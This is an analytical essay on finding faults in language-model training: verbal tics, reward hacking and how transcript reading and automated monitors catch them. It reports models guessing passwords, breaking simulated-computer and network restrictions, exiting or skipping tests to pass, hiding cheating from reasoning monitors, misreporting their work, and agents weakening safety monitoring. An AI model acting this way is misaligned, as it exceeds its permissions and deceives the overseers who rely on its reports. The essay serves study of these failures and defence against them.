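OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. According to a copy of the release note on devicebase, this was to simplify the options and improve response quality; the note doesn't mention goblins. Users who had chosen Nerdy were moved to the default personality. If their replies then mentioned goblins only as often as everyone else's, total mentions should have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI recorded a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking and attributes it to the retirement.

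The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy setting, which had produced most of the goblins. It still used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy out of the comparison.

The November investigation might have prevented this. OpenAI does not report whether it broke down that first count by personality. If the goblins were already concentrated in the Nerdy personality, the breakdown would have been an easy way to find the source months earlier. But the company had several tics to investigate and the rise looked harmless, so it had little reason to make goblins a priority.

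When OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, employees immediately noticed the model's references to goblins. The company added an instruction to the model's prompt forbidding talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI published a few days before explaining the reason for the ban.

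*goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on LessWrong, describes an attempt to reproduce the habit and concludes that reinforcement learning was probably not the cause. The tests took about an hour and covered five GPT-5 models, with most prompts repeated ten times per model. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins in one of ten replies, and the three later models never did. When asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten, while GPT-5.5 never did.

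The author called the study surface-level, and its prompts were poorly suited to detecting the habit. The models used goblins as metaphors while explaining other things, such as legal trouble, and a one-word answer is too short to include one. Ten replies are also too few to rule out a moderately rare habit. If a model mentions goblins in 5% of its replies, a sample of ten will contain none about 60% of the time. OpenAI had the advantage of searching real conversations, where the metaphors had already appeared.

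### Why the usual metrics missed it

OpenAI says the goblins differed from bugs that lower an evaluation score or cause a spike in a training metric and "point back to a specific change". The goblins became more common gradually, over several releases. A single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, so a person reading one transcript had no reason to report it. Employees and regular users noticed the habit when they saw the same unusual word in unrelated conversations.

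Tests can sometimes reveal a biased reward indirectly. In the experiment with the planted word bias, the model trained on one dataset scored 27.3 on a test of following instructions, while a model trained without the bias scored 33.3. But the biased model scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat quality (9.5 against 8.5), so a developer who watched only that test would have seen an improvement.

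A metric can directly reveal a spreading style if it measures the right detail. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to write software tools. Early in training, code with several helper functions tended to earn high rewards, and the model began to write more of it. By step 6 it was writing elaborate helpers, but it no longer gave any function the name specified in its own description of the tool. The reward curve barely showed this, but the researchers were already counting mismatched names because the names had to match for the tool to work. Nobody at OpenAI had a similar reason to count goblins before the safety researcher asked.

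With some methods, developers can search for a verbal habit without knowing the word in advance. Wu and colleagues cite research that found words which had become unexpectedly common across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. A developer could similarly compare an old and a new model's answers to the same prompts and list the words whose use had grown most. With enough text, "goblin" would probably have appeared on the list, although someone would still have had to pick it out from many harmless changes.

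Another option is to have a language model read many responses together. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), GPT-4o read batches of responses and summarised any recurring patterns. It found that the smallest model tested began nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately". Goblins would have been much harder to find because, at 55 per 100,000 replies, a batch of 100 would have had only about a 5% chance of containing one.

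People notice some habits more easily than others. A commenter in the Hacker News thread recalled that ChatGPT had once overused "verdant", and thought this had attracted less attention because the word is less conspicuous. OpenAI also found pigeons and raccoons when it searched more widely, but only after people had complained about goblins.

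## Manual review during training: the computer-use environments of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a case in which people found cheating on computer tasks by reading transcripts while the model was still in training. Such cheating takes many forms, so there is no single word to search for, as there was when OpenAI counted its model's uses of "goblin".

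The model's reinforcement learning included computer-use tasks, in which it worked on a simulated computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The simulated computer, the instructions and the scorer make up an environment. Anthropic's simulated computers are complex and realistic, which gives the model many ways to cheat. For example, if the developers block one way of running code, the model may find another.

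Relatively early in the run, manual review showed that some environments favoured rollouts in which the model took destructive actions. In a small fraction of the training tasks, the model started at a login screen, but the prompt did not supply the right credentials. These tasks rewarded the model for guessing common passwords or, in more extreme cases, creating its own means of access.

Anthropic does not report how many training transcripts the reviewers read, or whether they chose them at random. Experts read hundreds of transcripts for the whole alignment assessment, which also covered tests of the finished model. The case is therefore good evidence that reading transcripts can find such a fault, but not of how much reading it takes.

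### Why an impossible task teaches cheating

Anthropic does not name its training method, but GRPO shows why a login screen without credentials is a bad training task. If only one of eight attempts completes the task, and it does so by guessing the password, that attempt gets the same large advantage (+2.65) as the first all-words answer in the Connections example. The update then makes the model more likely to guess and less likely to report honestly that it cannot log in.

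A loophole in a solvable task does less damage at first. If four of the eight attempts solve the task honestly and a fifth cheats, all five get an advantage of about +0.77. Training still reinforces the cheating, but much less strongly, and it reinforces each honest solution as much as the cheating.

The pass rate for the login tasks would rise from zero, just as it would if the model were learning a difficult skill. A developer could read the first successful attempts at tasks that no model used to pass. It would be better to check beforehand that each task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends this check to outside organisations that test its models' hacking abilities, because agents often look for other ways to complete a task they cannot solve as intended.

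### How far the behavior had spread

To find out whether the behavior was limited to the faulty environments, Anthropic built a test from simulated computers that had not shown the problem in training. Each task again required a login that the model had no credentials for. Every production Claude model that Anthropic tested tried to obtain credentials in 100% of rollouts. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways of breaking the simulated computer's restrictions in about 20% of its rollouts.

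Anthropic concludes that the behavior had generalized widely. The test shows that it also occurred outside the faulty environments, but it can't show how much this training run contributed, because earlier models did the same. Those models may have learned it from similar faulty tasks, or models may try passwords whenever they get stuck. Testing a version of Mythos 5.1 saved before reinforcement learning would help separate these explanations. If that version guessed passwords less often, the training would be the likely cause.

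The reviewers had also seen other kinds of reward hacking in the computer-use tasks, such as searching for files that contained the answers and tampering with the simulated computer. Anthropic built further tests with new tasks and new simulated computers, and Mythos 5.1 hacked the reward in about 15% of rollouts.

Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment in the training mix and flagged around half of them for either rewarding hacking or leaving an opening for it. The model may not have exploited every opening, so this does not mean that half of its rewards came from cheating.

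Anthropic removed the flagged environments from future runs until it could improve them, and added new environments designed to discourage hacking. It does not report restarting the Mythos 5.1 run or returning to an earlier version of the model, as it had in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Reading transcripts early in the run helped Anthropic protect later models, but tests of the finished Mythos 5.1 still found the behavior.

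### Why earlier checks missed the problem

Anthropic already tested new environments by having models try to cheat in them. But it had tested these environments with older, less capable models, which could not find some of the hacks that Mythos 5.1 found. It later improved its testing process but did not retest the older environments with it, so an environment could stay approved while the models training in it got better at exploiting it.

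Anthropic has since found that weaker models can discover more of these hacks if they have much more computing time and suitable prompts and tools. This may be partly because they get more tries. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a hack in one attempt, it has about a 10% chance of finding it in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 300. More attempts won't help if the hack is beyond the model's ability, so a developer still has to retest old environments when it has a stronger model.

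A month-long review earlier in the year had not solved the problem, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults including reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its reinforcement learning almost certainly came after the freeze. Anthropic required new certification for every repaired environment. If it did not require this for unflagged environments, that would explain how old faults survived.

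Automated classifiers also read transcripts during training, but they often could not tell whether an action on a simulated computer should count as a hack. Trying a common password is reasonable if the user forgot to provide it and would not object, but it is a break-in if the login screen is meant to keep the model out. A classifier that reads only one transcript may not be able to distinguish these cases. A person who compares the transcripts and rewards of several rollouts of the same task can see that the task supplies no credentials and that only rollouts that get past the login earn any reward. This is clear evidence that the task is flawed, even if people disagree about whether a particular guess was wrong.

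The wording of a task can determine what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, it used the engine in none of five games. Five games are too few to estimate a rate, but a model that still used the engine half the time would have only a 3% chance of playing all five without it. The earlier engine use may therefore have been partly a misunderstanding, and a classifier could not have determined this from the moves alone.

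A model's explanations can also mislead an automated reviewer. In a later investigation, Anthropic studied four incidents in which Claude models that had been told they had no internet access broke into real computer systems during security tests. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic's new monitors of the models' reasoning would have missed this incident because that reasoning led them to classify it as causing no real harm.

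Some parts of that investigation were easier to automate. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Searching for web addresses is easier than searching for inappropriate uses of a login screen, which requires first defining which uses are appropriate.

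Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left the flagged environments in training longer than necessary. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

A random audit can catch faults that are common enough. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a different fault, which exposed the model's private reasoning to the scorer in 8% of Anthropic's environments. Redwood argues that someone who knew what to look for would probably have caught it by auditing 100 random examples of what the scorer received. If 8% of the examples were affected, a sample of that size would have had a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. The login tasks were only a small fraction of the training mix. If they made up 0.1% of the transcripts, a random sample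 of 100 would have had about a 10% chance of including one, so a developer would do better to sample each type of environment separately.

### Attempted and rewarded cheating in coding tasks

Automated screening was more informative for coding, where the classifier had a narrower task. Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, to find rollouts in which the model being trained tried to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the materials it was meant to use, and to judge whether the attempt had earned a reward. Anthropic sampled rollouts from every training step and compared the results with those for earlier models.

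| | Mythos 5.1 | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts in which cheating earned a reward | about 0.06% | 0.12% to 0.44% |
| Rollouts with an attempt to cheat | lowest of the models compared | roughly 20% to 28%, including Mythos 5.1 |

The figures for rewarded cheating come from a large family of coding environments, while the figures for attempted cheating come from environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of the earlier models. Dividing one by the other therefore gives only a rough success rate. If 20% of rollouts contained an attempt and 0.06% earned a reward by cheating, about one attempt in 330 succeeded.

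The rate of rewarded cheating tells a developer how often training directly reinforces cheating. It depends on both the model and the environments, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that the model is honest. Suppose an earlier model attempted to cheat in 25,000 of 100,000 rollouts and 1% of the attempts succeeded. It would have been rewarded for cheating in 250 rollouts, or 0.25%. The rate could then fall to 0.06% for either of two reasons:

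| Change | Attempts | Share of attempts that succeed | Rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers close loopholes | 25,000 | 0.24% | 60 rollouts, or 0.06% |
| Model tries to cheat less often | 6,000 | 1% | 60 rollouts, or 0.06% |

Mythos 5.1 looks more like the case in which developers closed loopholes. Attempt rates in the comparison ranged from 20% to 28%, so its rate was at most about 30% lower than any other model's. Its rate of rewarded cheating was at least 50% lower. If the two sets of environments are similar, fewer attempts can't explain the whole difference, so a larger share of the attempts must have failed.

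The attempt rate indicates what would happen if a new environment contained a loophole. If a model tries to cheat in 20% of its rollouts, a group of 16 rollouts has about a 97% chance of containing at least one attempt, compared with under 2% if it tries in only 0.1%. At the higher rate, cheating through an easy loophole would probably be rewarded almost immediately, and training would start to reinforce it. A developer who saw only the low rate of rewarded cheating would not know how much training relied on keeping the environments free of loopholes.

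Attempts can also remain common even if they never succeed. Suppose the model looks for hidden tests, finds nothing and then solves the task properly. The proper solution earns the reward, but GRPO reinforces the search too. If rollouts with a search pass as often as rollouts without one, training on average neither encourages nor discourages searching. A developer who wants fewer attempts would have to penalise them separately, which risks teaching the model to hide them.

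An attempt to cheat is also harder to judge than a success. When cheating has earned a reward, the environment clearly has a fault. Anthropic warns that whether an attempt is bad often depends on the context. For example, a programmer looking through a folder for documentation may come across the tests by accident. Anthropic also does not compare attempt rates between models that trained on different environments.

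Even the 0.06% depends on how well Opus 4.8 recognised cheating. If it wrongly flagged one honest rollout in 5,000, those errors would account for 0.02 percentage points, a third of the reported figure. It could also miss cheating that a stronger model disguised well. Anthropic used the same judge for every model, which makes the comparison fairer, but the judge may not be equally good at detecting each model's cheating.

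Another classifier in the card shows how a fair comparison can leave out a new problem. It looked for clear cases in which the model searched for or used credentials it should not have. On environments that had been in training since the earliest models in the comparison, it flagged fewer than 0.01% of rollouts for every model and none for Mythos 5.1. Across Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer environments, it flagged 0.43% of rollouts, all from outside the older set. A developer who looked only at the older set would have concluded that there was no credential problem. Anthropic does not report how many of the flagged rollouts came from login screens.

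### Reasoning about the grader

Anthropic also monitored how often the model mentioned being graded, which it calls verbalized grader awareness. It asked Opus 4.8 to mark whether each transcript contained such a mention. Opus 4.8 did not count transcripts whose prompts mentioned a grader. Anthropic thinks most of the flagged cases did not involve an attempt to exploit the grader, so the measure was an early warning sign rather than a count of cheating.

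Most of the long coding rollouts already contained reasoning about graders at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate then stayed fairly constant. Anthropic checked this by separating coding from other tasks and, within each group, long rollouts from short ones. Long rollouts mentioned graders more often, and the typical length changed during training, so a change in the mix of lengths could by itself have moved the overall rate.

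Each point on Anthropic's chart combines a sixth of the training run, so a rapid rise near the beginning might not show. The chart is better evidence against a steady climb throughout training. OpenAI found such a climb in o3 and newer models, which reasoned more about grading and oversight as some of their reinforcement learning went on. Mythos 5.1 may have had less room for an increase because its rate was already high.

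Anthropic also compared Mythos 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 on tasks from 16 coding environments chosen for their high rates of grader awareness, and found similar rates in the two models. In environments meant to train good behavior, the rate for Mythos 5.1 was only about 5% at the end of training, but Anthropic considers grader awareness there more worrying. A model that knows it is being graded on its honesty may learn to satisfy the grader instead of becoming honest. These rates include only awareness that the model expresses in writing. Anthropic separately found unwritten awareness by examining the model's internal activity.

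### What changed with the next model

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Claude Mythos 5.1 on 9 November, again as one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. According to the outline in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new system card again covers reward hacking during training and verbalized grader awareness. It also has a section on impossible tasks, which the previous card had listed among the blind spots of Anthropic's automated behavioral tests.

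cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the card's figures for tests in which a reviewer examined the model's internal activity. The reviewer judged that the newer model, Mythos 5.2, recognised a test and let this influence a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These tests took place outside training, so the figures are not comparable with the rates of verbalized grader awareness. cheema mainly complains that the card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

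In a small outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. When a line was added to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers only one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that developers should trust a low cheating rate less in a test of Fable 5.2 than in the same test of Fable 5.1.

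On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of rollouts overall, but hardly ever in most environments. After skimming the rollouts that the automated grader had flagged, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look at the code showed that Fable 5.2 had used different numbers from the ones it reported, and that the difference materially changed what its solution did.

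## How researchers read samples, and what they advise

Advice on reading a model's outputs more closely than peralice did at first predates today's language models, and much of it still applies.

### Advice from before language models

In August 2017 John Schulman gave a talk on debugging reinforcement learning, when most researchers in the field were training models to play games or move simulated robots. According to *DeepRLHacks*, an attendee's notes on the talk, he recommended looking at the lowest and highest rewards as well as the mean. The highest reward shows whether the model ever does the right thing, because training can then reinforce that behavior. He also found the length of an episode sometimes more informative than its reward, since a model that still loses every game may be taking longer to lose. OpenAI's *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* advises beginners to "measure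 everything".

Schulman also told his audience to watch a model act before training it, as well as checking these numbers. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a checklist for users of a popular software library, recommends watching the model too, because this can reveal that it is exploiting a bug in a video game even when the learning curve does not.

The best-known general advice is Andrej Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), which is mostly about image recognition. Karpathy starts from the observation that training "fails silently". A mistake in ordinary software often stops the program with an error message, but a badly configured network usually trains anyway and works a bit worse. For example, a programmer may mirror some of the training images but forget to mirror their labels. The network can still do well, because it learns to recognise mirrored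 images and mirrors its answers to match. SmolLM3's duplicated seed was also a silent failure.

Karpathy therefore spends hours looking through thousands of training examples before writing any model code, and has found duplicates and corrupted labels this way. He looks at the data again just before it enters the network, after converting the numbers back into a readable form. He calls this the only "source of truth" because it shows what the network receives. The same check on SmolLM3's training conversations could have shown Hugging Face that the personas were missing.

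In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training data during the run, so a developer can't finish this inspection beforehand. Auriel, who has worked on Google's Gemini models, complains in *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell* about teams that argue over whether to retrain a failing model or fix its tests when nobody has opened a transcript. Corbitt likewise tells developers to look at their rollouts.

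### A reading routine

These researchers' advice and the cases suggest an order of work that starts with saving the text. *9 Lessons I Learned While Doing RL Post-Training for LLMs* recommends logging at least a few answers at every step. Thinking Machines' training software records the reward and length of each turn in every rollout, but because of its default limit on full transcripts, a developer may find the highest-scoring rollout and have no transcript of it to read. Raising the limit solves this but uses more storage. Saving the text of a few random rollouts, plus those with the most extreme scores, takes less.

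Next, the developer reads some rollouts at random to learn what is typical. The first few in a file may not be typical, because a dataset may be sorted by topic or difficulty. Auriel takes about 90 minutes to read ten transcripts of a model using tools, and checks whether a person could have done each task with the same information. In 2017, Schulman similarly suggested checking whether you could control the system yourself from what the model observes. Such a check would have revealed Anthropic's impossible login tasks.

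If a reader finds no fault in n randomly sampled transcripts, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 clean transcripts, up to about 10% of rollouts could still have a fault. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 clean transcripts, or 45 hours of reading at Auriel's pace.

Reading the highest and lowest scores is a quicker way to find faults in the scoring. Karpathy advises sorting the data by anything one can think of and looking at the extremes, which he says almost always uncover bugs. Auriel looks for high-scoring rollouts that did not deserve their score. *9 Lessons* describes a simple case in which a model was at first rewarded only for the format of its code. The model produced code blocks, but the code often failed to run.

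Low-scoring samples can reveal a scorer that punishes good work or a task that nobody could complete. Auriel also compares at least five failures on the same type of task to see whether the model goes wrong at the same decision each time. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether failures share a cause.

When a verifier gives only 1 or −1, thousands of rollouts can tie for the highest score. The most useful ones to read are passes on tasks the model usually fails, because GRPO reinforces those passes most strongly. It also helps to compare a pass and a failure from the same group, because their differences show how the update is changing the model.

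In either case, the reader has to check what the model did against what it reported. One coding transcript in Auriel's guide runs to 185 messages and ends with a summary in which the model says it has eliminated the error it was asked to fix. Its work passed all the tests it had written itself but failed the reference tests.

Comparing early rollouts with late ones shows what training has changed. Karpathy follows a model's predictions on one fixed set of test examples throughout training. Using the same prompts each time is important because developers often change the tasks during a run. Cursor, for instance, selected and created harder tasks as Composer 2.5 improved during training. Late rollouts from such a run might be longer and contain more errors even if the model's habits had stayed the same. Hiding which answers are early and which are late also makes readers less likely to see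 only the improvement they hope for.

When a curve changes, the developer should read rollouts from just before and just after the change, as Corbitt did when the reward for his Hacker News titles jumped. This also applies to curves other than reward. OpenAI researchers used a language model to flag cheating during training, and when they saw small spikes in the number of flags, they read the flagged transcripts. They found that many spikes came from attempts to exploit a weakness in one particular task. Few such exploits would have changed the average reward noticeably.

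### Counting what the reader noticed

People remember striking examples and easily mistake them for typical ones. A reader who finds a model cheating inventively may spend a week on something that happens once in 100,000 rollouts. Schulman warned about a similar error with numbers. He described a chart comparing three copies of the same algorithm on seven tasks. The copies differed only in their random seeds, but one seemed to be the best.

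The remedy is to count the pattern after noticing it. Suppose a reader sees a model skip a test in 3 of 20 rollouts. The observed rate is 15%, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. The reader should then write down what counts as skipping a test and apply that definition to a few hundred new rollouts. They should leave out the original 20, because they picked the pattern after it stood out in those. OpenAI checked its researcher's hunch about goblins in this way, then compared answers to the same task with and without goblins to learn whether a reward scored the goblin answers higher.

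Some oddities are too rare to count when a reader first notices them. Auriel advises logging anything completely new at once, however minor it seems, and classifying it later. With a shared log, three colleagues could then discover that they had each seen the same oddity in unrelated tasks.

### OpenAI's monitor, with and without the reasoning

A person who takes nine minutes to read a transcript can't keep up with a large training run, so developers increasingly give the job to other language models. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes how OpenAI did this in 2025 while training what was then its most advanced model. The model had to add features to programs so that all the tests passed. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, read the transcripts during training and looked for signs that the newer model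 had cheated or skipped the tests.

The model being trained found two tricks that worked in nearly every environment. In one, it used the command "exit(0)" to exploit a bug that let it quit before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised a "SkipTest" signal from its own code, which made the testing software skip the test. Once the researchers knew about these tricks, they could find nearly every use with a simple text search. They treated the search results as the correct answers when testing two versions of the monitor, one that saw only the model's actions and final output and one that also saw its reasoning.

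| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks | Share of flags that were one of the two tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning as well | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

If 1,000 rollouts had used one of the tricks, the monitor with access to the reasoning would have caught 950 of them and flagged about 284 others. The monitor without that access would have caught 600 and flagged about 141 others. Some of the additional flags are correct, because Baker and colleagues had asked the monitors to look for any kind of cheating and the text search covered only two kinds. However, the tricks were very common at the time. With a rarer form of cheating, honest rollouts would probably make up a larger share of the flags.

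The reasoning helps because it often states a purpose that the code leaves unclear. In one transcript, the model wrote that a proper solution would be hard and that the tests checked only one function. It then considered whether it could "fudge" the result, and rewrote the function to always return "true". Without the reasoning, a reviewer might mistake code like this for unfinished work.

The monitor was only slightly better than people at detecting the two widespread tricks. The researchers noticed the early exits at the same time as the monitor. The monitor noticed the skipped tests first, but Baker and colleagues think the team would have noticed them soon after, because a trick that common turns up even in a small sample. After each discovery the team fixed the bug, and the rate of cheating fell quickly.

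The monitor was more useful for tricks that worked on only a few tasks. It caught the model writing empty placeholder functions where the tests were weak, reading the expected answers from the test files, and making its own copy of a software library to replace the functions that checked its work. Few of these would appear in a random sample of 20 rollouts.

Nobody knows how many such tricks the monitor missed. The 95% applies to two tricks that the team already knew about and could search for. Baker and colleagues report finding few other tricks that the monitor didn't flag, but they call this anecdotal and acknowledge that there may be many that nobody has noticed.

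### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

A developer with a good monitor may want to lower the reward whenever it flags a rollout. Baker and colleagues tried this in a separate experiment with a less advanced model, which was able to edit the tests but had been instructed not to. To measure cheating without relying on the monitor, their software undid any changes to the tests and ran them again. A solution counted as cheating if it had passed the first time but failed the second.

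With a small amount of training, penalising flagged reasoning produced a more capable model that cheated no more than one trained without the penalty. With more training, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. The monitor then flagged little, although the repeated tests showed that the model still cheated a lot. A developer who watched only the number of flags would have concluded that the problem was going away.

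This is why Redwood Research was concerned that some of Anthropic's environments had exposed the model's reasoning to the scorer. It also gives developers a reason to fix the task when a monitor finds cheating, instead of punishing the reasoning that revealed it. Baker and colleagues suspect that even fixing the task could slightly affect the reasoning, because if developers close only the loopholes the monitor detects, the model may drift towards others that it misses. They had found no evidence of this when they wrote.

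### Cursor's auditors

Cursor used what it calls "agentic monitoring tools" while training Composer 2.5. It trained the model on 25 times as many artificial tasks as it had used for Composer 2. For one kind of task, Cursor had an agent remove a feature from a working program, and Composer had to write the feature again. The program's original tests determined the reward.

Such a task has a loophole if the removal leaves any trace of the old code. Composer once found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, worked out the file's format and recovered the description of a deleted function. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode, a program's compiled form, to reconstruct part of an outside library. OpenAI's monitor had caught its model doing much the same with compiled Python files that contained the reference solution, so leftover compiled files are an obvious thing to check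 for before a run.

Cursor says the monitoring tools let it find and diagnose these problems, but gives no rates or sample sizes. The two cases show that automated reviewers can find elaborate cheating, but not how reliably.

A later Cursor post, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, examines transcripts from tests of finished models. An auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix known bugs in public software. The auditor saw the task and the whole transcript but not whether the attempt had passed, so the result could not influence its judgement. It found that the model had looked up the published fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and had taken it from the project's stored history in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

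Cursor then repeated the test with the history removed and internet access restricted, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of the successes relied on a retrieved fix, those successes covered about 55% of all the tasks, but the score fell by only 14 points. The model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. This estimate is rough, because the restrictions also removed some legitimate uses of the web. Researchers need an experiment like this one to measure how much a score depends on a behavior, because a count only shows how common the behavior is.

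### Finding what nobody asked about

An automated reviewer mostly finds what its instructions describe. As Auriel puts it, "You can't write a detector for something you've never seen". OpenAI's monitor could detect a wide range of tricks because they were all ways of cheating tests, but its instructions didn't call for flagging a goblin.

Developers can partly get around this with open-ended summaries, like the GPT-4o summary that revealed a small model's "Unfortunately" habit. They can also ask a model how a batch of transcripts differs from one earlier in the run. A person then has to read the original transcripts, because a summary can exaggerate one odd case or make a harmless habit sound sinister. If the pattern is real, the developer can define it narrowly and have an automated reviewer count it across the whole run.

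People also need to read some transcripts that the reviewer did not flag. Suppose a reviewer flags 200 of 10,000 rollouts, and people confirm that 180 of the flags are right. They then have a good estimate of how often its flags are correct, but they don't know how many faults it missed in the other 9,800. If they read 100 of those and find two faults, the 9,800 may contain nearly 200, about as many as the reviewer found. An estimate from so small a sample is very uncertain, but it would be reason enough to read more.

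Anthropic has combined several of these approaches. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) was the company's first with a detailed alignment assessment, which includes a review of behavior during reinforcement learning. To track dangerous capabilities, the company tested versions of each model saved at different points in training, generally running every test on each version. Its subject experts reported their findings from safety tests during fine-tuning, in time for the team to improve later versions.

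A finding is more useful while a developer can still act on it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training.

### Agents that watch the run

Developers now also use agents to monitor training runs, which can include checking curves and logs as well as text. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much such agents speed up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that from 1 August to 18 October its agents succeeded without human intervention in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models.

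The 79% in the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, is the agents' success rate on monitoring assignments, not the share of faults they found, as the headline suggests. These can differ widely. If only five of 100 assignments involved a faulty run, an agent that always reported a healthy run would be right 95 times and miss all five faults. To know how far to trust the agents, a developer would want to plant known faults, such as a reversed reward or a missing system prompt, and count how many the agents report.

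Agents can also interfere with monitoring. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI published an incident report on 20 October about two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behavior. If agents can edit the monitoring code, a sudden drop in flags is a reason to check that code before concluding that the model has improved.

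## Why averages show some faults and hide others

People and agents can read only part of what a large run produces, so developers still depend on averages to tell them when to look more closely. If a share p of the rollouts changes its reward by d, the mean reward moves by

p × d

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in 0.06% of coding rollouts. If each of those rollouts would have scored 0 without cheating and scored 1 with it, cheating raised the mean score by 0.0006.

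The mean also varies by chance from batch to batch. For n independent pass-or-fail rollouts with a pass rate of q, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n). For example, in a batch of 1,024 rollouts with a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 0.016, which is about 26 times the shift from cheating. To reduce the standard error to half the shift, a developer would have to average about 2.8 million rollouts, or about 2,700 batches, and by then the pass rate would have changed for other reasons.

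Some invented faults show how much depends on p and d:

| Fault | Share of rollouts (p) | Change in reward (d) | Shift in the mean | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating at Mythos 5.1's rate | 0.06% | +1 | +0.0006 | 0.04 |
| One task type gets worse | 2.5% | −0.2 | −0.005 | 0.3 |
| An exploit starts to spread | 10% | +1 | +0.1 | 6 |
| An exploit takes over | 99% | +1 | +0.99 | 63 |
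| Cheating on tasks the model can already solve | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The all-words exploit in OpenPipe's Connections run was obvious on the chart because it came to dominate the model's answers. In the last row, every rollout contains cheating, but the mean doesn't change because the model would have passed without it.

Real batches are usually noisier than this, because GRPO makes several attempts at each prompt, and these tend to pass or fail together. If the 1,024 rollouts are 16 attempts at each of 64 randomly chosen prompts, and the model solves each prompt either every time or never, the standard error is 0.5/√64, or about 0.06.

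Developers can miss a fault because it is rare, affects only one subset of the rollouts, raises the score they are watching, or grows slowly from one release to the next.

### Rare faults

Detecting a rare fault by counting cases takes far fewer rollouts than detecting it from a change in the mean. The mean includes ordinary passes and failures, which vary a lot, whereas the count of a particular kind of cheating is normally close to zero. If the cheating occurs in 0.06% of rollouts, 10,000 rollouts contain about six cases, and the chance that they contain none is about 0.25%. A reviewer who can recognise the cheating therefore needs thousands of transcripts rather than the millions needed to detect it from the mean.

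Anthropic searched for rare behavior in this way while training Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized several hundred thousand transcripts from across the run and rated how surprising or concerning each summary was. Researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training and learned that the model sometimes got around its training environment's network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

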